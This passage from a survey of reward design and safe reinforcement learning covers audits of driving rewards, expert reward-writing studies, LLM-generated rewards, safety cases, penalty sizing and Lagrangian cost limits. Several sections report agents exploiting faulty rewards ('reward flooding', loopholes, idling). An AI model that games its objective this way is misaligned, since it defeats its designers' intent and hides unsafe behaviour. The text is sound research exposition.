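| Tracking : undershoot | Falling level: tracking error | Falling level: undershoot | Rising level: tracking error | Rising level: undershoot |
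|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 303.5 | 1.414 | 50.7 | 4.056 |
| 1:10 | 266.8 | 0.011 | 67.6 | 3.655 |
| 1:20 | 293.2 | 0.517 | 88.4 | 2.904 |
| 1:30 | 270.9 | 0.188 | 94.1 | 1.432 (overshoot) |

When the level was rising, better tracking did reduce the safety margin. Going from 1:0 to 1:20 reduced undershoot by 28% but raised the tracking error by 74%. The 1:30 result measures overshoot, so it isn't comparable. The undershoot figures also need caution, because the formula counts the whole climb from 30% as undershoot, yet the reported values are far smaller than the tracking error. The researchers must have measured something narrower.

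When the level was falling, the 1:10 policy had both the lowest tracking error and the least undershoot. Seoung and Lee suggest that the penalty gave the agent an extra learning signal. The result can't be a simple effect of the weights, because a policy that is best on both measures is best at every ratio, leaving aside the small bonus near the target. The other three training runs therefore failed to find a policy that would have scored higher on their own rewards. Chance may have contributed, as may the potential-based bonus, which a second learning program adjusted separately in each experiment.

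The falling-level policies may have tracked the target poorly. If the errors are in squared percentage points, as the formula implies, 266.8 corresponds to a typical distance of 16 points from the target. The level started only about 20 points away, so it probably stayed high for much of the run and had little opportunity to fall below 50%.

*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 22-megawatt reactor with eight control drums, which are rotating cylinders with a neutron-absorbing layer on one side, so turning them raises or lowers the power. The agent has to match a changing power demand. Each second, it earns 2 points minus the difference between actual and demanded power, measured as a percentage of full power.

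The team trained one agent to send the same command to every drum and another to send eight separate commands. A third also sent eight commands, but its reward included a penalty for uneven movement:

R = 2 − |power error| − k × (largest drum command − smallest drum command)

They compared these agents with a conventional feedback controller and with a system in which eight copies of one policy each moved a single drum. The short test lasted 200 seconds and the long one 20,000 seconds.

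| Controller | Error, short test | Drum movement, short test | Error, long test | Drum movement, long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.37% | 92° | 0.006% | 97° |
| One command for all drums | 0.15% | 92° | 0.26% | 97° |
| Eight commands | 0.13% | 228° | 2.22% | 2,471° |
| Eight commands with penalty | 0.15% | 101° | 0.68% | 352° |
| Eight copies of one policy | 0.39% | 95° | 0.19% | 96° |

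In the short test, the agent with one command for all drums tracked much better than the conventional controller, without moving the drums more or exceeding temperature limits. Giving the agent eight commands reduced the error by only another 0.02 percentage points, and the drums moved two and a half times as far, partly in opposite directions. Tunkle and colleagues write that this would produce an undesirable power distribution in a real core. As with the coils on TCV, neither the reward nor the simulator accounted for the harm. The simulator treats the core as a single point, so opposing movements cancel out.

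The problem also appeared in the long test. The eight-command agent quickly turned several drums to the end of their range, leaving few to control the power. The agent with the penalty did not finish. Dividing its total error by its average error gives a run of only about 1,550 seconds. Outside training, the only stated reason for ending a run early is power above 110% of the maximum, so the agent presumably exceeded that limit.

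The penalty was hard to set. The team used a k of 1. At lower values, the agent behaved much as it did without the penalty, and at higher values it tended to keep all the drums still, which is even but useless. The agent with one command for all drums didn't need the penalty, because it couldn't move them unevenly.

### What a planted fault can show

These researchers could often say what caused the behaviour because they knew the fault and controlled the rest of the experiment. But the behaviour alone can mislead. In *Q-Learning Lab (2026)*, a teaching exercise, the designers varied the reward for falling into a pit on a small grid. With a reward of 20, the agent headed for the pit in all 10 training runs. It also headed for the pit with a reward of 5, and the designers first took this for reward hacking too. An exact calculation then showed that the pit is the best choice only when its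 reward is above 7.774, so at 5 the agent had learned badly. Nobody can do that calculation for a full-scale plant, so a designer there might rewrite a sound reward when the training was at fault.

Researchers also built the faults into most of these experiments. Pan and colleagues chose nine proxies that they expected to be informative, so five failures out of nine doesn't show how often an engineer's reward would fail. The "true objective" was also a formula, and it could cover only harms that somebody had thought of and the simulator could calculate. A test that relied on the microreactor simulator alone would have missed the uneven drums. Leike and colleagues similarly say that tests in their own worlds can reveal a problem but never prove that there isn't one.

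## Audits of published rewards and studies of the people who write them

Pan and colleagues deliberately put faults in their rewards. Other researchers have studied the faults designers introduce by accident, by checking the reward formulas in published papers and watching experts write new ones. In both kinds of study, more than half of the rewards had serious faults, even when the task was much simpler than driving a car.

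### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They included every paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They picked 10 of the 19 arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for details that the papers left out.

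They put the rewards through eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 rewarded a way of driving; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
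| Order of preference | A crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained policy exploits the reward | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
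| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or training set-up | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks cover nine papers because collisions were impossible in the tenth.

The first check is for the kind of bonus that Ng and colleagues warned about. For example, one paper's reward subtracted points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the mild example of a loophole, a racing car kept to the centre of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, even where another line was better.

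For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the teams used, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, the crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. The car makes up the penalty for wrecking itself by driving another fiftieth of a millimetre. (One of the seven failing rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.)

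### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

A reward can rank a parked car above a guaranteed crash and still penalize crashes far too lightly. Knox and colleagues measured this by calculating each reward's indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score.

One of the papers trained a car to cross an intersection. The reward was −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. They first scored three possible runs:

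- **Successful crossing:** 20 steps cost 0.2 points and arrival earns 1, for a total of 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps cost 0.1 points and the collision costs 10, for a total of −10.1.
- **Staying parked:** 100 steps cost 1 point, for a total of −1.

They then looked for the probability of success, p, at which the gamble of driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

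This gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. At that rate the car completes about 5.06 crossings for every crash, and the crash adds half a crossing. The total of 5.56 crossings, at 20 metres each, comes to 111 metres per collision, so under this reward a car that crashes every 120 metres scores better than one that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues then compared this distance with human driving. In the United States, drivers aged 16 and 17 have more collisions per kilometre than any other age group. The study multiplied their rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. All nine rewards had indifference points at higher collision rates than this estimate. The strictest reward's indifference point was about 1 kilometre per collision, which is roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate.

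The time limit also affects the result, although few designers would think of it as a safety setting. The intersection paper allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. With that limit and nothing else changed, a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1, and the indifference point falls to 47 metres per collision.

These figures are rough because the human rates include only collisions reported to the police, and Knox and colleagues had to guess several route lengths. Such errors are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap. The audit found formulas that would allow very dangerous driving, but it did not measure how many accidents resulted, and an indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. The car still loses points in every collision, so it may learn to drive much more safely than the reward requires.

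Designers have reason to keep the penalty small, because an unskilled agent that is penalized too heavily for each crash may learn not to move at all, like the microreactor agent that kept its drums still. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Choosing what to measure would still be difficult. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also says that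 driving researchers give too little attention to reward design, but it cites earlier work rather than a new count.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

An audit examines only the finished formula, whereas Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people from four US research universities design rewards. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had researched or used reinforcement learning or had passed a course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

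The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was hungry unless it had eaten in the previous step, and it could not eat while thirsty. It had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and had to return to the water to drink. The true objective was the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent was not hungry. Participants wrote a reward by assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

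The participants could have given 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, since all the available algorithms could learn from that. But 97% added rewards or penalties for other things. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true objective. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had specified the wrong task.

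The most common cause was that people ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number that seemed to fit. Of the participants, 83% did this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible.

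A rough calculation shows why. The agent earns about 0.3 points a step at the water. If it goes to the food in the opposite corner, it can eat for about 10 steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10 points. It then loses 9 points on the 9 steps back to the water and earns 2.7 on the 9 steps to the food again. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food.

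Knowing about this mistake did not always prevent it. Another participant warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

### How trial and error hides a fault

In a separate survey of 24 experts, Booth and colleagues found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, revising it until the agent's behaviour looked right. This method catches obvious faults, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, but it misses faults that do not show up in testing.

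One reason is that the test conditions may be too easy. The grid program chose new positions for the food and water each time a participant trained an agent. The two were in neighbouring corners in 8 of the 12 possible layouts, so a participant who tested a reward once had a two-in-three chance of an easy layout, where a faulty reward could produce exactly the right behaviour.

Designers may also fit the reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the grid task with different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked them by how well the agents did on the true objective. The rankings for different settings barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 steps in total with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 with 0.99.

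Of the 30 participants, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues concluded that 15 of the 22, or 68%, had overfitted their reward. One participant's early reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a million training steps with a standard algorithm. The participant rejected it for a reward that kept the agent fed for only 1,031 steps with the same algorithm.

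The 68% figure may overstate how many participants overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not check whether the final reward did better than the earlier one with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 people counted may have just picked a worse reward.

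Short tests can also hide a fault in a reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the agent time to find exploits that did not appear in the shorter tests. The hide-and-seek agents found one of their exploits after 380 million runs.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of adjustment. Designers may tune bonuses kept separate from the true reward, and may change the true reward when the agent's behaviour shows them something about what they want. The constraint the TCV team added after straining the coils is of the second kind. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the agent learn it.

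### Checking a reward against people's preferences

A designer can also test a reward without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask an expert to rank a set of runs and then count how many pairs the reward puts in the same order. If there are no ties, the score is:

alignment = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

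Eleven practitioners used this score to choose between two rewards for the hungry agent. They picked the better reward 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Without it, 55% of them did no better than chance.

The score treats all disagreements as equally serious, which is a weakness for safety. In one of the paper's examples, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips averages 4 points, so it ranks above the parked car. Only this pair of the six is in the wrong order, so the reward still has a fairly good alignment score of 0.67.

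Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for *Lunar Lander*, a simple spacecraft game. Agents trained on the rewards of the six who saw the alignment score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people, the averages are very uncertain. The reported standard error for the group of five is also 20 points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

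### Rewards written by language models

Eureka, an influential system from 2023, uses a language model to read the simulator's source code and write 16 candidate rewards. It trains a policy on each and reports figures on how every reward term behaved, which the model uses to write the next batch. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments.

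That comparison depends on a measure of success that people had already chosen. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. If the measure leaves out a limit, nothing in it would lead the system to add that limit.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained on such rewards often reach the goal but follow the instructions poorly. In the system it presents, a model reviews video of the trained robot as well as the figures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that this raised the score for following instructions from 0.47 to 0.70 on humanoid tasks. Another language model did the scoring, so the result shows agreement between models as much as agreement with people. In a small study with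 human judges, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that searching for higher benchmark scores did not necessarily bring the behaviour closer to what people intended.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found two common faults in rewards that a language model writes in a single attempt. One is "reward flooding", in which the agent can keep collecting bonuses without finishing the task, much as the CoastRunners boat did. The other is that the model misunderstands what the simulator's variables mean. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a simulated household, where rewards gave the agent credit for picking up the wrong type of object.

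Wang and colleagues then gave the model a diagnosis after a short training run and let it revise the formula. On a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate was 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without extra rewards. But much of the benefit came from describing the common faults to the model beforehand. When the method without revision also received that description, the remaining advantage of revising was not statistically reliable.

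In their task most relevant to safety, the agent must get through a gap in a strip of lava. Agents succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward, 38% with a reward the model wrote in one attempt, and 54% after revision. Results varied widely between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but the model's rewards did not make the crossing safer. The automatic diagnosis flags agents that earn a lot of reward but rarely succeed, so it would not flag one that succeeds while damaging something nobody measures.

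There is less evidence from physical robots. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, also has a language model choose the ranges for domain randomization. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that DrEureka's best policy made a real robot walk at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed policy. Even with a good reward, 15 of 16 sets of ranges led to jerky or unsafe movement on the robot when they were chosen without first working out which physical conditions the policy could handle.

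*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* points out that rewards written as code at least leave a record of what the robot was trained to do. A reviewer can calculate an indifference point for a reward formula written by a language model as easily as for one written by a person.

### The reward in a safety case

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), by Bragg of the missile manufacturer MBDA and Habli of the University of York, outlined a safety case for systems that keep learning in service. The argument rests on four claims: the system is safe as it stands, it stays safe when it changes its behaviour, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe.

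The choice of reward and cost supports the first two claims. Bragg and Habli say designers must justify this choice by the system's purpose and safety limits, and by what the people affected would accept. A cost that is too protective may remove the benefit of using a learning system, and one that is too lenient increases the risk. They do not say what evidence would show that a designer had found the right balance.

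*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), by a later team at York, adds detail to the process. It requires engineers to write the safety requirements before the reward. They then mark any requirement that conflicts with the goal, so that the people writing the reward know which trade-offs to expect. They record the reward and any separate cost function in a development log. A second team tests the policy against the requirements, using a plan that the developers have not seen.

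Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in hazardous zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses 0.1 for each step in a hazardous zone and 10 for a collision.

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in hazardous zones | Collisions |
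|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Second team, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Second team, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The developers' test suggested that the vehicle met every requirement, but the second team found that it failed at least one when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore sent the vehicle back for redesign. Even the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because an average of 16 steps in hazardous zones doesn't rule out individual missions with far more than 20.

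The example also shows why someone should check the recorded formula. As printed, it subtracts a cost that is already negative, so a collision would add 10 points. The low collision rate suggests this is a misprint and the team trained the vehicle on the correct version.

Such a log could usefully include an indifference point, which here is the crash rate at which driving and staying still score the same on average. Suppose the goal is 3 metres away, each metre of progress earns 1 point, and the vehicle avoids the hazardous zones. A successful trip then scores 3, a crash halfway scores −8.5, and staying still scores 0. Driving scores better than staying still as long as the vehicle crashes on fewer than 26% of its trips, but the safety requirement allows only 10%. The engineers could have found this mismatch before training.

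## Safety penalties and cost limits

When designers know that a reward leaves out a danger, the simplest fix is to subtract a penalty each time the danger occurs. They then have to choose the size of the penalty, and on the delivery cart, different sizes lead to four quite different behaviours. They can also set a cost limit, the amount of harm they will accept, and let the training program find a penalty that enforces it.

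### The delivery cart with a collision penalty

Suppose that a collision ends the run and subtracts K points from the score, and that a run also ends after 200 seconds if the cart has not arrived. An agent that stands still then scores −200, and one that crashes at once scores −K. For the two driving speeds, the formulas below subtract the full travel time even if the cart collides, which simplifies the arithmetic and changes the result by at most 0.2 points.

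fast = −20 − 0.01K

slow = −40 − 0.0001K

| Penalty K | Policy with the highest expected return |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 | Crash at once |
| About 20 to 2,020 | Drive fast |
| About 2,020 to 1.6 million | Drive slowly |
| Above 1.6 million | Stand still |

At each boundary, two policies score the same. Fast and slow driving, for example, score the same when K is 20 / 0.0099, or about 2,020. Knox and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to find indifference points for driving rewards.

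The cart's reward counts seconds, so the collision penalty K is also a length of time. Setting K to 2,000 treats a collision with a person as equal to about 33 minutes of delay, and the cart keeps driving fast. A penalty of 1.6 million equals 18.5 days. Above that, the cart stops delivering, although many people would rather have a slow cart than none. The problem is in the rest of the formula, which penalizes a delivery that never arrives by only 160 points more than a slow one. If the designers added 10,000 points for each arrival, the cart would keep driving slowly up to a penalty of about 102 million.

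The right range of penalties also depends on collision rates, which designers rarely know in advance. If the slow cart hit someone in 0.5% of runs instead of 0.01%, slow driving would be best only for penalties between 4,000 and 32,000. A designer who relied on the lower estimate and chose a penalty of 2,500 would get a cart that drives fast.

### How large a penalty has to be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that produces a safe policy whatever the task reward. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower chance of reaching an unsafe state. Their formula is:

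penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

D measures how long a run can last, as the average number of steps the slowest policy takes to finish from the worst starting point. C measures how much the agent's choices affect the risk, as the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. When a run can last many steps, the agent may have more to gain from an early, unsafe ending. If its choices barely affect the risk, only a large penalty makes the difference in risk show up in the return.

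In the paper's simplest example, the agent loses 1 point per step and starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is 1, the agent scores best by going straight there. D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2, and with any larger penalty the agent heads for the goal.

For the cart, rewards range from −1 to 0 and D is 200 steps. C is 0.0001, the difference in risk between driving slowly and standing still, so the formula gives 2 million. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their formula as an exact threshold, but a penalty of 1.6 million is enough here, so it is better to treat the result as an upper estimate. Under their definition, the safest cart is one that stands still, so with a penalty of 2 million the cart would stand still and make no deliveries.

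Designers can't calculate D and C without knowing the outcome of every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent estimate the penalty while it learns, by subtracting the highest value it has estimated for any state from the lowest. The estimate starts at zero. Where outcomes are random, it grows as the agent keeps entering unsafe states, so the agent needs accidents to learn how large the penalty should be.

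Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their estimated penalty on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where the agent's move was random a quarter of the time. They also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5, and found that small ones led to policies that ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the agent's moves more random.

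Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that raising the penalty beyond a certain point doesn't change the best policy in a deterministic system, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They start from the set of states in which the machine can still avoid failure forever. A cart that travels at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 5 metres to stop. When it is 3 metres from a wall, it is outside this set because it can't stop in time, even though it hasn't crashed yet.

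A policy that always stays within the avoidable set never incurs the penalty, so the penalty's size doesn't affect its return. A policy that fails can gain only a limited amount of reward, since each step's reward is bounded and discounted. Some finite penalty must therefore outweigh that gain, and so does every larger one. The cart in the corridor is different because people step out unpredictably, so even careful driving sometimes incurs the penalty. Raising K far enough can then make standing still the better choice.

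Massiani and colleagues also show that discounting increases the penalty needed when failure is delayed. With γ at 0.99, a penalty counts for 37% of its size if it arrives 100 steps after the action that made failure inevitable, and for 0.7% if it arrives 500 steps after. If a part breaks 500 steps after such an action, the penalty must be about 150 times as large as for an immediate failure.

**Very large penalties.** Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration. Suppose an untrained cart crashes in half its slow runs and the crash penalty K is 2,100, just enough to make slow driving the best policy for a skilled agent. The untrained cart's slow runs then average about −1,090, while standing still scores −200. The agent has to reduce its crash rate below 7.6% before driving slowly scores better than standing still, and it may learn to stand still long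 before that. Knox and colleagues advise starting with a small penalty and raising it later, which avoids this problem.

*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR Blogposts) reports a similar result for a simulated running robot. The robot earned reward for moving forward and lost reward equal to a weight times the torque, or twisting force, that its motors applied. It applied no torque and stayed where it was when the weight was 10 or 100, but moved its legs aggressively and tumbled when the weight was 0 or 0.00001.

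A weight that suits one implementation of a method may be far too high or too low for another implementation of the same method. In the original experiments, the robot's reward fell to −0.4 with a weight of 0.1. In the reproduction, its reward was still about 1,500 with a weight of 1.

### The constrained decision process and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit to the ordinary kind. The cost c(s, a) counts harm separately from the reward, and the limit d is the most that designers will accept. If J_R is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C its expected total cost, the problem is to:

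maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the cart, the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so J_C is the share of runs that end in a collision. Designers then have to decide how many collisions to accept, instead of how many seconds a collision is worth. They still have to anticipate a harm to include it in the cost.

Most training programs can only maximize a single number. The Lagrangian method therefore combines the reward and the limit, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

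L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

To see why this works, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_R. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_R within the limit.

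The training program works in the opposite order, fixing λ first and then improving the policy. This gives the same best value if the agent may choose between policies at random and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the agent simply trains on the reward r − λc. The multiplier is thus a penalty like K, and the program adjusts it after each batch of runs:

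λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it.

Suppose the cart's designers accept collisions in 0.1% of runs, so d is 0.001, and set η to 10,000. Suppose also that the agent always finds the best policy for the current penalty. While it drives fast, its collision rate is 0.01, so the multiplier λ rises by 90 at each update. Once λ passes 2,020, the agent switches to driving slowly. Its collision rate drops to 0.0001, and λ falls by 9 at each update until fast driving becomes best again. λ keeps oscillating around 2,020, and the agent drives fast in one update out of 11.

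This proportion is also the exact solution to the constrained problem. If q is the share of fast runs, the cart reaches its limit when:

0.01q + 0.0001(1 − q) = 0.001

This gives q = 1/11. The average journey takes 38.2 seconds, compared with 40 if the cart always drives slowly.

The designers get the average they requested, but about 91% of the collisions happen in the one run in 11 when the cart drives fast. Anyone in the corridor during a fast run faces a 1% risk of a collision, ten times the limit. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may not get this mixture, because if the last update happened to favour fast driving, the finished policy drives fast every time.

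### Limits that look beyond the average

The same weakness appears when a policy works in several settings. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) trained policies to plan simulated air missions in five scenarios, with a violation limit of 5%. Policies trained with expected-cost limits mostly stayed within it, but four of them had all their violations in a single scenario. A policy that breaks a rule in 20% of missions in one scenario and never in the other four averages 4%, which is within the limit.

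**Per-state limits** restrict the expected future harm from every state, not just from the start of a run. They would rule out the cart's fast runs, because the cart's average risk is 0.1% before it sets off but close to 1% once it is moving at 5 metres per second with most of the corridor ahead. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a program to estimate the chance of a future violation from each state. The agent maximizes reward while staying safe in states where that is possible, and looks for the safest available behaviour in the rest.

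**Chance limits** cap the share of runs with any violation. They would not stop the cart from mixing speeds. A collision ends the run, so the average number of collisions equals the chance of one. **Tail-risk limits** cap the cost of the worst runs, for example the average cost in the worst 1%. They make the most difference when harm varies in size.

Two policies for controlling a machine can both exceed its temperature limit for an average of 1 second per run, even if one does so for 1 second in every run and the other for 100 seconds in 1% of runs.

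| Measure | 1 second in every run | 100 seconds in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time over the limit | 1 second | 1 second |
| Chance of any violation | 100% | 1% |
| Average in the worst 1% of runs | 1 second | 100 seconds |

The chance limit favours the second policy, and the tail-risk limit favours the first. Designers need the tail-risk limit if brief overheating is harmless but long overheating melts a part. The chance limit suits them better if any overheating ruins the product.

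Another way to give bad runs more weight is an exponential utility, the approach that *Beyond Expectation* (2026) develops. Applied to a total cost C, it replaces the average with:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βC)]

A larger β gives the worst runs more influence. With β at 0.1 per second, the first policy in the table still scores 1, but the second scores about 54.

The choice of cost matters as much as the type of limit. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) tests simulated robots on assembly tasks with a peg, a gear and a nut. The cost for the constrained learners is the contact force above a set maximum, multiplied by its duration and added up over the run. If the maximum is 10 newtons, pressing at 15 newtons for a tenth of a second has a cost of 0.5, and so does a spike of 510 newtons lasting a thousandth of a second. The spike is far more likely to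 crack a part, but both count equally toward a limit on the total.

### Accidents during training and after it

A cost limit describes the policy designers want at the end of training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says that algorithms using such limits find policies that respect the constraints "at least approximately". The number of violations during training is a separate question, and benchmarks have often focused on the finished policy.

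Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, became a standard test. In one of its tasks, a simple simulated robot uses range sensors to find a goal among hazards. Researchers have used Safety Gym to compare Lagrangian methods with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty-based methods were better than CPO at finding useful policies within the limits.

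Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that such tests usually set a large cost limit, so a policy can pass while hitting hazards often. They made one task stricter by ending the run at the first collision and setting the constrained methods' cost limit to zero. Their estimated penalty outperformed CPO and a Lagrangian method on this task. The comparison covers only small simulated robots, and their method still needed collisions to estimate the penalty.

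In the more recent air-mission study, a standard algorithm without constraints broke a rule in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions, or 44%. The researchers tested each policy both by always taking its preferred action and by sampling actions at random from its output, as agents do in training. The Lagrangian version of the algorithm had 12 violations in 3,000 missions without sampling and 174 with it.

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, 5 of the 12 policies trained under expected-cost limits exceeded their budget when their actions were sampled. The paper attributes part of the violations under sampling to leftover exploration in policies that had not finished learning. A designer who switches off the randomness after training may therefore have a fairly safe policy, but the machine would have had more accidents while it was learning.

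In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) applied the Lagrangian method to a simulated power plant with a 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The agent chose the plant's power output at each step and lost reward for missing demand. It also had to keep two temperatures on the secondary cooling circuit within limits, because repeated large temperature changes can wear out components.

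The team wanted a chance limit on the whole run. Training methods can't easily optimize one, so they used a stricter condition:

chance of any violation ≤ expected number of steps in violation

If the policy averages no more than 0.01 violating steps per run, at most 1% of runs can contain a violation. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. If a typical violation lasts 100 steps, the same average allows only one run with a violation in 10,000.

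Their multipliers start at zero and can rise but never fall. This avoids the swings between safe and unsafe policies that a two-way adjustment can cause. On the delivery cart, such a multiplier would pass 2,020 and stay above it, so the cart would always drive slowly. But if an early batch of bad runs pushes the multiplier too high, it can't come back down.

The learned multipliers were compared with five fixed ones, using 30 test runs. The score in the table is the reward for following demand minus the number of violations.

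| Multiplier | Time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |

The learned multipliers ended up close to 0.4 and 0.5, so most of the improvement came from finding the right penalty size. A designer could have found it by trying five values, but a plant with many limits would need far more trials. The differences among the last four rows are small, and Sun and colleagues report only one result for each.

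The type of neural network made a much bigger difference. With a network that had a memory of earlier steps, the learned multipliers left the plant in violation 8% of the time, about 50 times as often. A Lagrangian method can increase the penalty for violations, but it can't ensure that the agent learns to avoid them.

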